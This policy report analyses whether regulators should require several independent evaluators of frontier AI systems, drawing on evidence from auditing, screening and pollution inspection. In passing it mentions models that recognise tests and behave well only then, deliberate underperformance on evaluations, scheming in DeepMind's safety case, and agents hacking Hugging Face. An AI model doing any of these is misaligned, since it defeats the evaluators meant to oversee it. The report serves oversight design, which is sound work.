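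The companies evidently didn't think a second auditor was worth the money, but that doesn't settle whether it was, because a company pays for the audit while much of the benefit goes to investors and lenders. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) studied Danish listed companies outside finance from 2002 to 2010. It found that joint audits cost more but made no significant difference to abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that neither its cash flow nor its normal business explains. The paper used this figure to judge audit quality because a large one can be a sign that managers have manipulated the accounts.

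Abnormal accruals are a crude measure, and Denmark has few listed companies, so joint audits may have had a benefit that the study couldn't detect. Rare frauds, for example, might hardly affect the averages. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the higher fees bought better audits.

Forvis Mazars' *Audit fees benchmark and market structure of listed public interest entities* (2024) attributes France's low audit costs to joint audits. Forvis Mazars is an audit firm that promotes joint audits. Its comparison also lists Denmark among the cheaper countries, although nearly all Danish companies had long since switched to one auditor. The Danish study is better evidence because it compares companies within one country.

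### When each auditor relies on the other

*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents a theoretical model in which a joint audit by one big firm and one small firm can produce less precise evidence than a single audit. Each firm pays for its own effort, but both benefit if either finds a mistake, so each is tempted to do less and rely on the other.

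In the running example, a little free-riding is enough to cancel the benefit of a second evaluator. One evaluator working alone misses 20% of dangerous systems. If two evaluators with independent errors each become careless enough to miss 45%, together they still miss about 20% (0.45²), so the second adds nothing. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, this happens when each misses only 33%. In either case, any further carelessness makes the pair worse than one diligent evaluator.

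Something like this seems to have happened in Denmark, where people spoke of "lunch auditors", apparently meaning second auditors who contributed little. A study by H2A, the French audit regulator, found that such cases were probably not widespread. It concluded that joint audits alone can't ensure that major frauds are detected, but can help if both auditors are good and sufficiently different. That is plausible, although H2A supervises the French system and the Danish figures don't show how often those conditions hold.

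### Where the second check helped

| Second check | Combining rule | Gain | Cost | Main shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | Either reader can recall, or discussion decides | 7–13% more cancers found | 3 to 6.5 false alarms per extra cancer | Cancers that the X-ray does not show |
| Drug trial | Both trials must succeed | Useless drugs succeed by chance once in 1,600 times instead of once in 40 (calculated) | $30–150 million, and more effective drugs fail | Same endpoint or design |
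| Company auditor | Both firms sign one opinion | No significant difference in Denmark | Higher fees | Each firm relies on the other |

Second checks showed the clearest gain where the second checker repeated the whole job. A second radiologist reads the entire mammogram, and in the study of 99,013 screenings the second reader didn't know the first verdict. Joint auditors divide the accounts and share responsibility for one opinion, so either can more easily do too little. Radiologists also get better feedback than auditors, because later tests often show which radiologist was right. Three fields are too few to separate these explanations, and the fields differ in many other ways, including who pays the checker.

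The regulator should require each evaluator of an AI system to test the same serious risks in full and submit its own verdict before the two discuss their findings. The rule should not copy the joint audit, in which auditors divide the work and issue a shared opinion.

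## How do developers and evaluators react to a multiple-evaluation rule?

Joint auditors can be tempted to leave the hard work to each other, so adding a second checker may change how well the first one works. Developers might also respond to a rule requiring several AI evaluations by relying on evaluators to catch their mistakes, looking for lenient evaluators, or making their systems safer before anybody tests them. These reactions could cancel the statistical gain from a second evaluation or add to it.

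### When more guards bring less security

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear sites hurried to add guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure for three reasons. A larger force is more likely to include someone who is secretly helping the attackers and could undermine all the other guards (common-mode error). Guards may slacken if they expect their colleagues to do the job (social shirking). People who feel well protected may also take more risks (overcompensation).

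Each extra evaluator with deep access to a company's systems is another organisation that could leak the company's secrets, perhaps including a model's weights. If each evaluator independently had a 1% chance of a serious leak, five would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026). There seem to be no public figures on how often this happens.

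Two evaluators could each shirk an expensive test because they assume the other will run it. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes two pilots who each had to identify a pair of helicopters. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

The harm from shirking depends on how quickly effort falls. In Sagan's example, a guard alone is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a proportional reduction is more plausible. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's alternatives.

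| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every column, but a fifth makes things much worse in one and slightly better in the others. Bunn notes that no public data showed which curve was right, and the same is true of AI evaluators. Bunn suggests using mock attacks to learn more. Researchers could similarly give models with planted flaws to evaluators working alone and to evaluators who know that others are checking the same model. The evaluators shouldn't know which models have planted flaws, because people seldom slacken when they know they are in an exercise.

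A developer overcompensates if it does less safety work because it expects outsiders to catch any problem. If two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.4, adding the second lowers the false-pass rate in the running example from 20% to 10.4%. The developer would have to make dangerous systems nearly twice as common to cancel that gain. This is possible, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI developers react this way. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three problems and found support for common-mode error and shirking, but not for the idea that overcompensation makes extra guards backfire. But a simulation can't show how real managers would behave.

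### An experiment with pollution auditors

Better evidence on behaviour comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of its more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory chose and paid. The regulator could withdraw auditors' licences for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The system still worked badly. Plants paid about $500 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about $850. Some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

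Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 473 plants to either the old system or the new one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of about $950 from a central pool. Engineering colleges also made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to recheck a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned higher fees.

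Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit 29% of the time. The reforms cut this to about 6%. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of the auditors' readings under the old system fell just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came largely from the change in auditors' incentives and can't be explained just by better auditors joining the new system.

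The factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly above. Similarly, more reliable AI evaluations would probably encourage developers to make safer systems, but only if failing had serious consequences.

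### Independence or a second look?

The back-checks were a kind of second evaluation, but the experiment can't separate their effect from the effects of random assignment, central payment and the accuracy bonus, which were part of the same reform. Duflo and colleagues expect back-checks alone to be weak, because a plant that chooses its auditor can still reward leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent back-check, so the possibility of being caught may matter by itself.

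A second experiment increased inspections without changing how plants hired auditors. The same researchers report early results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Teams of retired staff from the regulator raised inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 per plant each year. The regulator then cited plants for violations more than twice as often, but did not impose significantly more of its costly penalties. Pollution fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a later analysis, also found only a slight improvement in compliance. It estimated that inspections reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator chose which plants to inspect as when the same number of inspections were assigned at random.

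The two effects on pollution are too imprecise to show that independence works better than repetition. The extra inspectors also didn't depend on the plants for their fees, so the comparison doesn't separate repetition from independence. Neither experiment tested the equivalent of a simple rule requiring two AI evaluations, because neither made plants hire a second auditor of their own choice. In Gujarat's old market, a second auditor would probably have reported another figure just below the limit.

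### Who should choose the evaluators?

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the legal research group LawAI, argues that AI developers who select and pay their evaluators will get lenient ones. An evaluator known for strictness would lose business to competitors, as a strict credit-rating agency can. There seems to be no public case of a developer dropping an evaluator for being too harsh, although private contracts would make such a case hard to notice.

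If developers do shop around, the choice of evaluators can matter more than their number. Suppose that eight of the ten available evaluators each pass 20% of dangerous systems, that the other two each pass 80%, and that their errors are independent. If a system must pass two evaluators and a regulator picks them at random, 9.6% of dangerous systems get through. If the developer picks the two lenient ones, 64% do. A single evaluator picked at random would let through 32%, half as many as the two the developer chose.

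Those who want private verifiers to compete for developers' business reply that governments understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They propose that governments set the safety outcomes and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let developers volunteer for certification in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach, emphasises in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate.

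Competition could well produce better tests, but licensing prevents leniency only if the government can detect lenient evaluations. Gujarat's auditors already had licences, competitors and limits on how long they could serve a client, and many still misreported. Protection from lawsuits would also make a pass more valuable, giving developers a stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator. A licensing system would need something like back-checks, in which the regulator repeats some evaluations or sends evaluators models with planted flaws.

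Developers may also prefer a narrow evaluation to a lenient evaluator. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes a New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Adding a second strict evaluator doesn't improve safety if both answer the wrong question, so the regulator should also set the scope of the evaluations.

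### Letting insurers choose

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that trusted a lenient evaluator would risk its own money, so it would have a reason to want an accurate one and to pay for a second evaluation whenever the expected reduction in claims exceeded the cost. Trout (2024) proposes a government version, in which developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, priced according to risk.

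Insurers would have difficulty setting the price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. *The coverage gap* cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not price a failure in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once.

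A limited policy also gives the insurer too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the policy pays at most $500 million, and a second evaluation would lower the chance of the disaster by one in 1,000. The evaluation is worth $100 million to society but only $500,000 to the insurer, so the insurer would not pay $2 million for it. Insurance could also make developers less careful. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* argues that making the developer bear part of each loss and pay a premium based on risk can limit this effect, but accepts that simultaneous losses remain a problem. Mandatory insurance therefore seems better suited to fraud or software failures than to pandemics.

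### When evaluators see each other's verdicts

Even an honest evaluator can make a second evaluation useless by reading the first one before reporting its own result. Suppose one in five submitted systems is dangerous, and evaluators A and B have the error rates from the running example. If B's test indicates a danger, the system has a 67% chance of being dangerous. But if B also knows that A passed it, the chance is only 31%, assuming independent errors. B could reasonably conclude that the system is probably acceptable. If B always reports the more likely conclusion, B will pass every system that A has passed, and the pair's false-pass rate will stay at 20% instead of falling to 4%.

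This is called herding. B's reasoning is correct, but the regulator never learns that B's own test found a danger. The regulator could avoid this by asking evaluators to report their own results separately from their overall opinion. It should also tell them how much risk is acceptable, since a 31% chance of danger is far too high for a pass. Reputation can cause herding too, because a new evaluator may hesitate to fail a model that a famous evaluator has cleared.

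The developer's response can also sway an evaluator. In the small experiment *Who Audits the Auditors?*, AI auditors sometimes dropped a valid objection after the audited party explained itself without offering new evidence.

### Who controls publication

A developer that controls publication can still publish only the favourable results, even if it hires strict evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

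Anthropic told Reuters this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to working with it. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The companies have legitimate secrets, but those secrets can also be evidence of a model's risk.

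On 15 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic was developing three levels of access. At the highest level, six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators need approval to publish. This is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's policy of giving developers no power to remove unfavourable findings. If both organisations judged the same risk under these terms, the public could expect to see a failing result from METR but might not see one from SecureBio.

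Evaluators may also soften a report even when the developer can't veto it. METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which agents using OpenAI's models set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. After feedback from OpenAI, they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote the report. A legal requirement could make evaluators bolder, because a developer could no longer respond to criticism by refusing all outside evaluation.

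### Which remedies would help?

Having a third party assign the evaluators is probably the most important remedy. It would stop developers from directly shopping for favourable evaluators, and it was part of the package of reforms that worked in Gujarat. Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, gave the same advice in Quartz's *India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited*. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while few organisations can evaluate frontier AI. A lottery could also assign a biology test to a hacking specialist. The regulator should therefore draw from a list of qualified evaluators for each risk and choose a second evaluator that uses a different method. Assignments could last several years, since evaluators need time to learn how a company works.

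Pooled funding would complement assigning evaluators to developers by preventing developers from paying more for a favourable verdict. The pool has to pay enough for a thorough evaluation, as Gujarat's did. Developers would still have some influence, because evaluators also depend on access to the model. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for broad access and protection from retaliation, and a law that creates a pool should guarantee both.

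Donations are an alternative to a pool, but donors may have their own interests. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the backers of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, include an AI insurance company, employees of AI developers, and Fathom. A compulsory levy on all large developers would be more predictable, and no single payer could threaten to withdraw.

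Registration would make abandoned evaluations visible. Suppose again that one in five systems is dangerous, that developers have half of all systems evaluated, and that they publish only passes. Without a register, a system with no published result has a 29% chance of being dangerous. If a public register shows that an evaluation of that system began, the chance is 67%. Registration takes little effort and should come before the evaluator receives access. Otherwise developers could get an informal opinion first and register only the evaluations they expected to pass.

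Mandatory disclosure goes further, since the regulator would learn what each evaluation found. Evaluators should send every full report directly to the regulator, including unfinished ones. They should also publish at least the verdict, the scope and a note of any redactions, though publishing everything could reveal how to misuse a model. Disclosure might also discourage developers from commissioning extra evaluations. That loss would be smaller if the law already required enough evaluations of each serious risk.

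The best protection against herding is for evaluators to work in parallel and submit their verdicts before seeing each other's and discussing disagreements. This also takes less time than working in sequence, although the developer has to support several teams at once. Evaluators can't build on each other's discoveries until late in the process, so the regulator should allow time for further tests after the discussion. Even with sealed verdicts, evaluators can miss the same problems if they all ask the same questions or work from the same list of dangers.

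The EU has a different safeguard for medical devices. A manufacturer applies to a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to certify devices. Article 53 of the Medical Device Regulation forbids the manufacturer to apply to another notified body at the same time for the same assessment. The manufacturer must also declare any earlier application that it withdrew before a decision or that another body refused. This makes it harder to try several bodies and use only the most favourable result, but the manufacturer still chooses where to apply first.

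Copying the EU's ban exactly would forbid the multiple evaluations that the rule is meant to require. An AI regulator could instead appoint all the required evaluators itself and refuse to count a pass from anyone else. Developers could still pay for other tests to improve their systems, but a favourable result could not replace a fail from an appointed evaluator. The duty to declare refused and withdrawn applications is worth copying unchanged, because each new evaluator would learn where earlier ones had found problems. The evaluator should receive those details only after submitting a first verdict, so that earlier evaluators' conclusions do not influence it.

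## How much confidence does agreement between evaluators justify?

If evaluators submit sealed verdicts and all of them pass a system, the regulator still has to decide how much to trust their agreement. For that, it needs to know what share of passing systems are dangerous, which can't be worked out from the false-pass rate (the share of dangerous systems that pass) alone.

### What a second pass adds

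Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems and 100 of them are dangerous. With the error rates from the running example, one evaluator passes 20 of the dangerous systems and 810 of the acceptable ones. A system that has passed has a 20 in 830 chance of being dangerous, or 2.4%. If a second evaluator's errors are independent of the first's, 4 dangerous systems and 729 acceptable ones pass both evaluations, so the chance falls to 0.5%. If the two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.4 on both dangerous and acceptable systems, about 10 dangerous systems and 761 acceptable ones pass both, and the chance is 1.3%.

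Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

$$\text{odds of danger after the verdicts}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{verdicts}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{verdicts}\mid\text{acceptable})}.$$

The first pass divides the odds of danger by 4.5. A second pass divides them by 4.5 again if it is independent, but by only 1.8 in the correlated case.

| Verdicts | Chance of danger, independent errors | Chance of danger, correlation of 0.4 |
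|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% |
| One pass | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Two passes | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| One pass, one fail | 16% | 16% |
| Two fails | 88% | 63% |

These figures also depend on how common dangerous systems are among those submitted. If half were dangerous, a system that passed two correlated evaluations would still have an 11% chance of being dangerous.

More agreement can even be a bad sign. In the earlier blind-spot example, a tenth of dangerous systems have hidden hazards and always pass. Two passes lower the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to 1.5%, and a third doesn't change it, but ten passes in a row raise it to 3.1%, which is higher than after a single pass. The chance rises because an acceptable system would probably set off at least one false alarm in ten evaluations, so a spotless record is suspicious. A model that recognised every test and behaved perfectly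 in each could produce such a record. If systems with hidden hazards set off random false alarms as often as acceptable ones do, the chance of danger would instead level off at about 1.1%.

### Two lines of evidence for one claim

Safety engineers sometimes support one claim with two different lines of evidence, which is called a multi-legged argument. The safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used two legs to support a claim about how reliable its protection software was.

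Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, explain why one argument may not be enough. Suppose a protection system handles about 4,600 test demands without failing. If the tests are realistic, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. But if there is a 1% chance that the tests are unrealistic, the remaining doubt could be as much as 2% instead of 1%. More tests of the same kind can't bring that limit below 1%, but a second argument that doesn't depend on the tests being realistic might.

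The legs can use different kinds of evidence, or two teams can judge the same evidence without communicating, as two evaluators do when they read the same developer's file. If each of two legs gives 90% confidence, together they give 99% only if they are independent, which Bloomfield and Littlewood think is unlikely in practice. As a warning, they cite physicists, who for more than a century were too confident in their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, even though scientists worldwide were checking each other's work.

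### A model with two legs

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculate how much confidence a second leg of an argument adds. The claim is again that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

In the testing leg, engineers run the system many times and see no failures. But the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right, could be faulty and miss failures. In the verification leg, engineers prove mathematically that the program matches its specification, but the specification may itself be wrong. Littlewood and Wright make the worst-case assumptions that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every program passes verification if the specification is wrong. They also assume that a system is generally less reliable if its specification is wrong.

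In one example, each leg of the argument alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would give 1.4%.

Even this example is favourable. Its numbers imply that the oracle is wrong 29% of the time when the specification is wrong, but 62% of the time when the specification is right, so each leg tends to be sound where the other is weak. Littlewood and Wright expect the two mistakes to occur together in practice. If the correlation were equally strong but positive, with everything else unchanged, the formula would give a doubt of about 9%. In another of their examples, where the mistakes do occur together, testing alone leaves a 7.4% doubt and adding verification lowers it only to 6.2%.

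### How good news can lower confidence

A second leg can also lower confidence, even if its result is favourable. In the clearest example, an expert starts with 80% confidence in the claim. A successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. Both together raise it to only 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests increases the doubt nearly ninetyfold.

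The intermediate figures make it possible to follow what happens:

1. At first, nearly all of the expert's doubt is that the system may be unreliable even though its specification is correct.
2. The tests almost eliminate that possibility. The main remaining worry is that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, which has a 0.04% chance.
3. The verification then succeeds. This would be surprising if the specification were correct, because the expert believes that fewer than 1% of systems are perfect and that verification almost never passes an imperfect one. If the specification is wrong, success is certain. A success is therefore roughly 100 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a correct one.
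4. The chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong rises to 3.7%. In that case the system is probably unreliable, and the tests are no comfort because the oracle would have missed the failures.

Verification alone is still useful because it replaces a 20% doubt with one of about 3%. After the tests, almost none of the original doubt remains, so verification mostly adds suspicion.

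Littlewood and Wright don't say that this happens often. They point out that some of the assumed beliefs look unrealistic, such as the near certainty that the specification is correct. They take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce the effect. They found no example of the reverse, in which successful tests lowered the confidence that a successful verification had given.

The effect is probably rare, but the reasoning applies to AI evaluations. A clean result is weak evidence if a broken test would have given the same result. Before counting a pass, a regulator could ask the evaluator to show that the same test detects a flaw planted in another model.

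### Is varied evidence always better?

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this question. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier show that this isn't always true. They distinguish two ways evidence can vary. It can come from sources that have different reasons for being wrong, or it can concern different consequences of the hypothesis.

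One of Claveau and Grenier's examples translates easily to AI. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model has a one-in-three chance of having any particular harmful ability, and an acceptable model has a 1% chance. An evaluator has a 75% chance of being reliable. An unreliable evaluator has about a one-in-three chance of being the kind that always reports a harmful ability, and otherwise it never reports one. After one report of a harmful ability, the chance that the model is dangerous is 79%. The table gives the chance after a second report. The figures for a single evaluator are Claveau and Grenier's, and the others follow from their formulas.

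| Source of the second report | Same ability | Different ability |
|---|---|---|
| Same evaluator | 79% | 67% |
| Independent evaluator | 94% | 93% |

In this example, when the same evaluator reports a second harmful ability, the probability that the AI system is dangerous falls, because even a dangerous system seldom has both abilities, while an evaluator who always reports harm would report both. The probability that the evaluator always reports harm rises from 39% to 67%. Using a separate evaluator matters much more here than testing a separate ability. In Claveau and Grenier's model, two fully independent sources are always better than two that are either both reliable or both unreliable, but testing a different consequence is sometimes worse than testing the same one again.

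The effect of partial independence is more disputed. Claveau (2013) found that making sources slightly more independent could sometimes weaken the support they gave. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence was inconsistent and that the counter-examples disappear with a better one. The dispute doesn't affect the table, where the evaluators' reliability is either fully shared or fully independent.

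Claveau and Grenier keep the thesis as a rule of thumb because more variety helped in roughly three quarters or more of the situations they modelled. The rule seems reasonable for regulators too, as long as they look for evaluators with different weaknesses before they look for different subjects.

### Confidence in AI safety cases

Some AI developers have begun to write safety cases. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence in a small part of a safety case about misuse for cyberattacks. All seven components of that part had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole part required about 99.3% confidence in each component, which they thought would be very hard to achieve.

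They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. If each component had two independent arguments, each argument would need only about 92% confidence. But if the arguments' errors had a correlation of 0.4, each would need about 98.3%, so most of the benefit would disappear.

Overall confidence also depends on how the claims support the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, consider three supporting claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. If the three are independent and all must be true, overall confidence is 61%. If each independently supports the whole conclusion, it is 99.7%. If they overlap completely, it is 90%, the same as for the strongest claim alone. Three evaluators who clear a system of three different risks are in the first situation, so a regulator who treated their findings as three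 checks on the same risk would be far too confident.

Bloomfield and Rushby also allow for doubt about independence, but their method can be too pessimistic. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%, which combine to give 99.5% if the two are independent. They multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two are different enough, and get 89.5%, which is lower than testing gives alone. If the two overlapped completely, the 95% from testing would remain, so a weighted average of 99.5% and 95%, or about 99%, seems more sensible.

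Google DeepMind used a two-legged argument when it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The company said a scheming model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini had neither. Lacking either would be enough, so the conclusion could still hold if one leg were wrong.

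Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that the two legs of the safety case shared important weaknesses. Both assumed that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. Both legs also relied on behavioural tests, and nobody had shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. The reviewers thought the results were moderate evidence that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. They declined to put a number on the strength of the evidence, partly because the items of evidence overlapped. That was probably wise, since any number would have depended mostly on a guess about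 the overlap.

### Estimating what both teams missed

When evaluators produce lists of flaws instead of a single verdict, the overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search the same model separately. Team A finds 20 flaws and team B finds 15, including 10 that A also found. B found half of A's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams found 25 different flaws, which leaves about 5 that neither has seen.

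This is the capture–recapture method. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a task in which an AI system should use it to estimate how many different documents a collection holds, from the overlap between sources. For two teams, the estimated number of unseen flaws is

$$\frac{(\text{found only by A})\times(\text{found only by B})}{\text{found by both}}=\frac{10\times5}{10}=5.$$

The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws. Suppose the model has 40 flaws, 16 easy and 24 hard. Each team finds 12 of the easy ones, with 9 in common. A also finds 8 hard ones and B finds 3, with 1 in common. The totals are still 20, 15 and 10, so the estimate is still 5 unseen flaws, but the true number is 15, of which 14 are hard. The easy flaws make B look better at finding flaws overall than it is. A shared blind spot is worse, because the model could have another 100 flaws that neither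 team can find, and the totals and the estimate would stay the same.

The estimate will be too high if the teams divide the work and search different areas, because they will then find few of the same flaws. It is also unstable when the numbers are small. With 8 shared flaws instead of 10, the estimate would be about 11 unseen flaws, and with 12 it would be 2.

The method is still useful as a warning. If two teams search the same area and their findings barely overlap, they have probably missed a lot. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that they have found nearly everything. The regulator needs each team's own list of findings, because a merged report doesn't show which ones overlap.

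### What to do when evaluators disagree

A split verdict, with one pass and one fail, should be treated as a sign of danger rather than as half a pass. Split verdicts are rarer when evaluators' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.4, about 12% of systems get one, compared with 19% when errors are independent. A regulator that sees far fewer split verdicts than expected should therefore suspect that the evaluators' errors are correlated, unless the evaluators are more accurate than it had assumed.

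Evaluators do not always use the information in disagreement. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), says that disagreement between red teamers "is often reported as undesirable and then discarded". Averaging also loses information. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of danger at 2% and another at 40%. The average is 21%, but if the second evaluator has made the model produce a working attack, the true figure is close to 100%. If the second evaluator misread a software error as an attack, 2% may be about right. Bloomfield and Rushby use a simple average only when each claim covers a separate and equally important part of the problem, a condition that two verdicts on the same risk do not meet.

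When evaluators disagree, the regulator should investigate why. It should first check whether they tested the same version of the model with the same access and pass criteria, since differences in grading and benchmarks explained much of the variation in the joint government tests. The evaluator who passed the system should then try to reproduce the other's finding. If the failure is real and serious enough to put the system above the risk limit, the earlier pass no longer counts for much. If the evaluators still disagree, a new test of the disputed point is better than a third general evaluation, which might only produce a majority against the one evaluator who found the danger. For the most serious risks, release should wait until the investigation is finished.

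The regulator should also record what caused each disagreement and who turned out to be right. Over time, these records would show which dangers each evaluator misses, and so which evaluators are worth appointing together. They would not show the dangers that both evaluators missed, so the regulator would still need to test evaluators with planted flaws and collect reports of harm after release.

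## Do AI companies and laws now provide duplicate checks, and at what cost?

By December 2026, some leading developers had given outside evaluators access to their internal systems, and lawmakers had begun to write outside checks into law. But most of these arrangements give each evaluator a different subject, so the checks don't duplicate one another. None seems to include a rule for combining conflicting verdicts.

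### The White House accord

President Trump and the executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks this. A committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

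The accord provides some redundancy because the auditor repeats the internal team's check, but only one of the two checkers comes from outside the company. If the auditor objects, the committee has to get the problem fixed, which is different from holding back a release until the auditor is satisfied.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed on 3 December to "hire an external auditor" by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A company could therefore hire its auditor on time and release several models before the auditor's first report. The accord also has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger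 safety measures*).

Each company chooses its own auditor and method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from formal standards, but the definitions are in fact missing. Auditors may use different methods, but no model benefits from that variety if each company has only one auditor.

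### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. METR has the highest of its three tiers of access, and SecureBio has the lowest. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that Anthropic was also working with Accenture and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face.

According to Reuters, evaluators on the middle tier will get more information than those on the lowest and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic said its other partners, including Accenture, had more limited access than METR.

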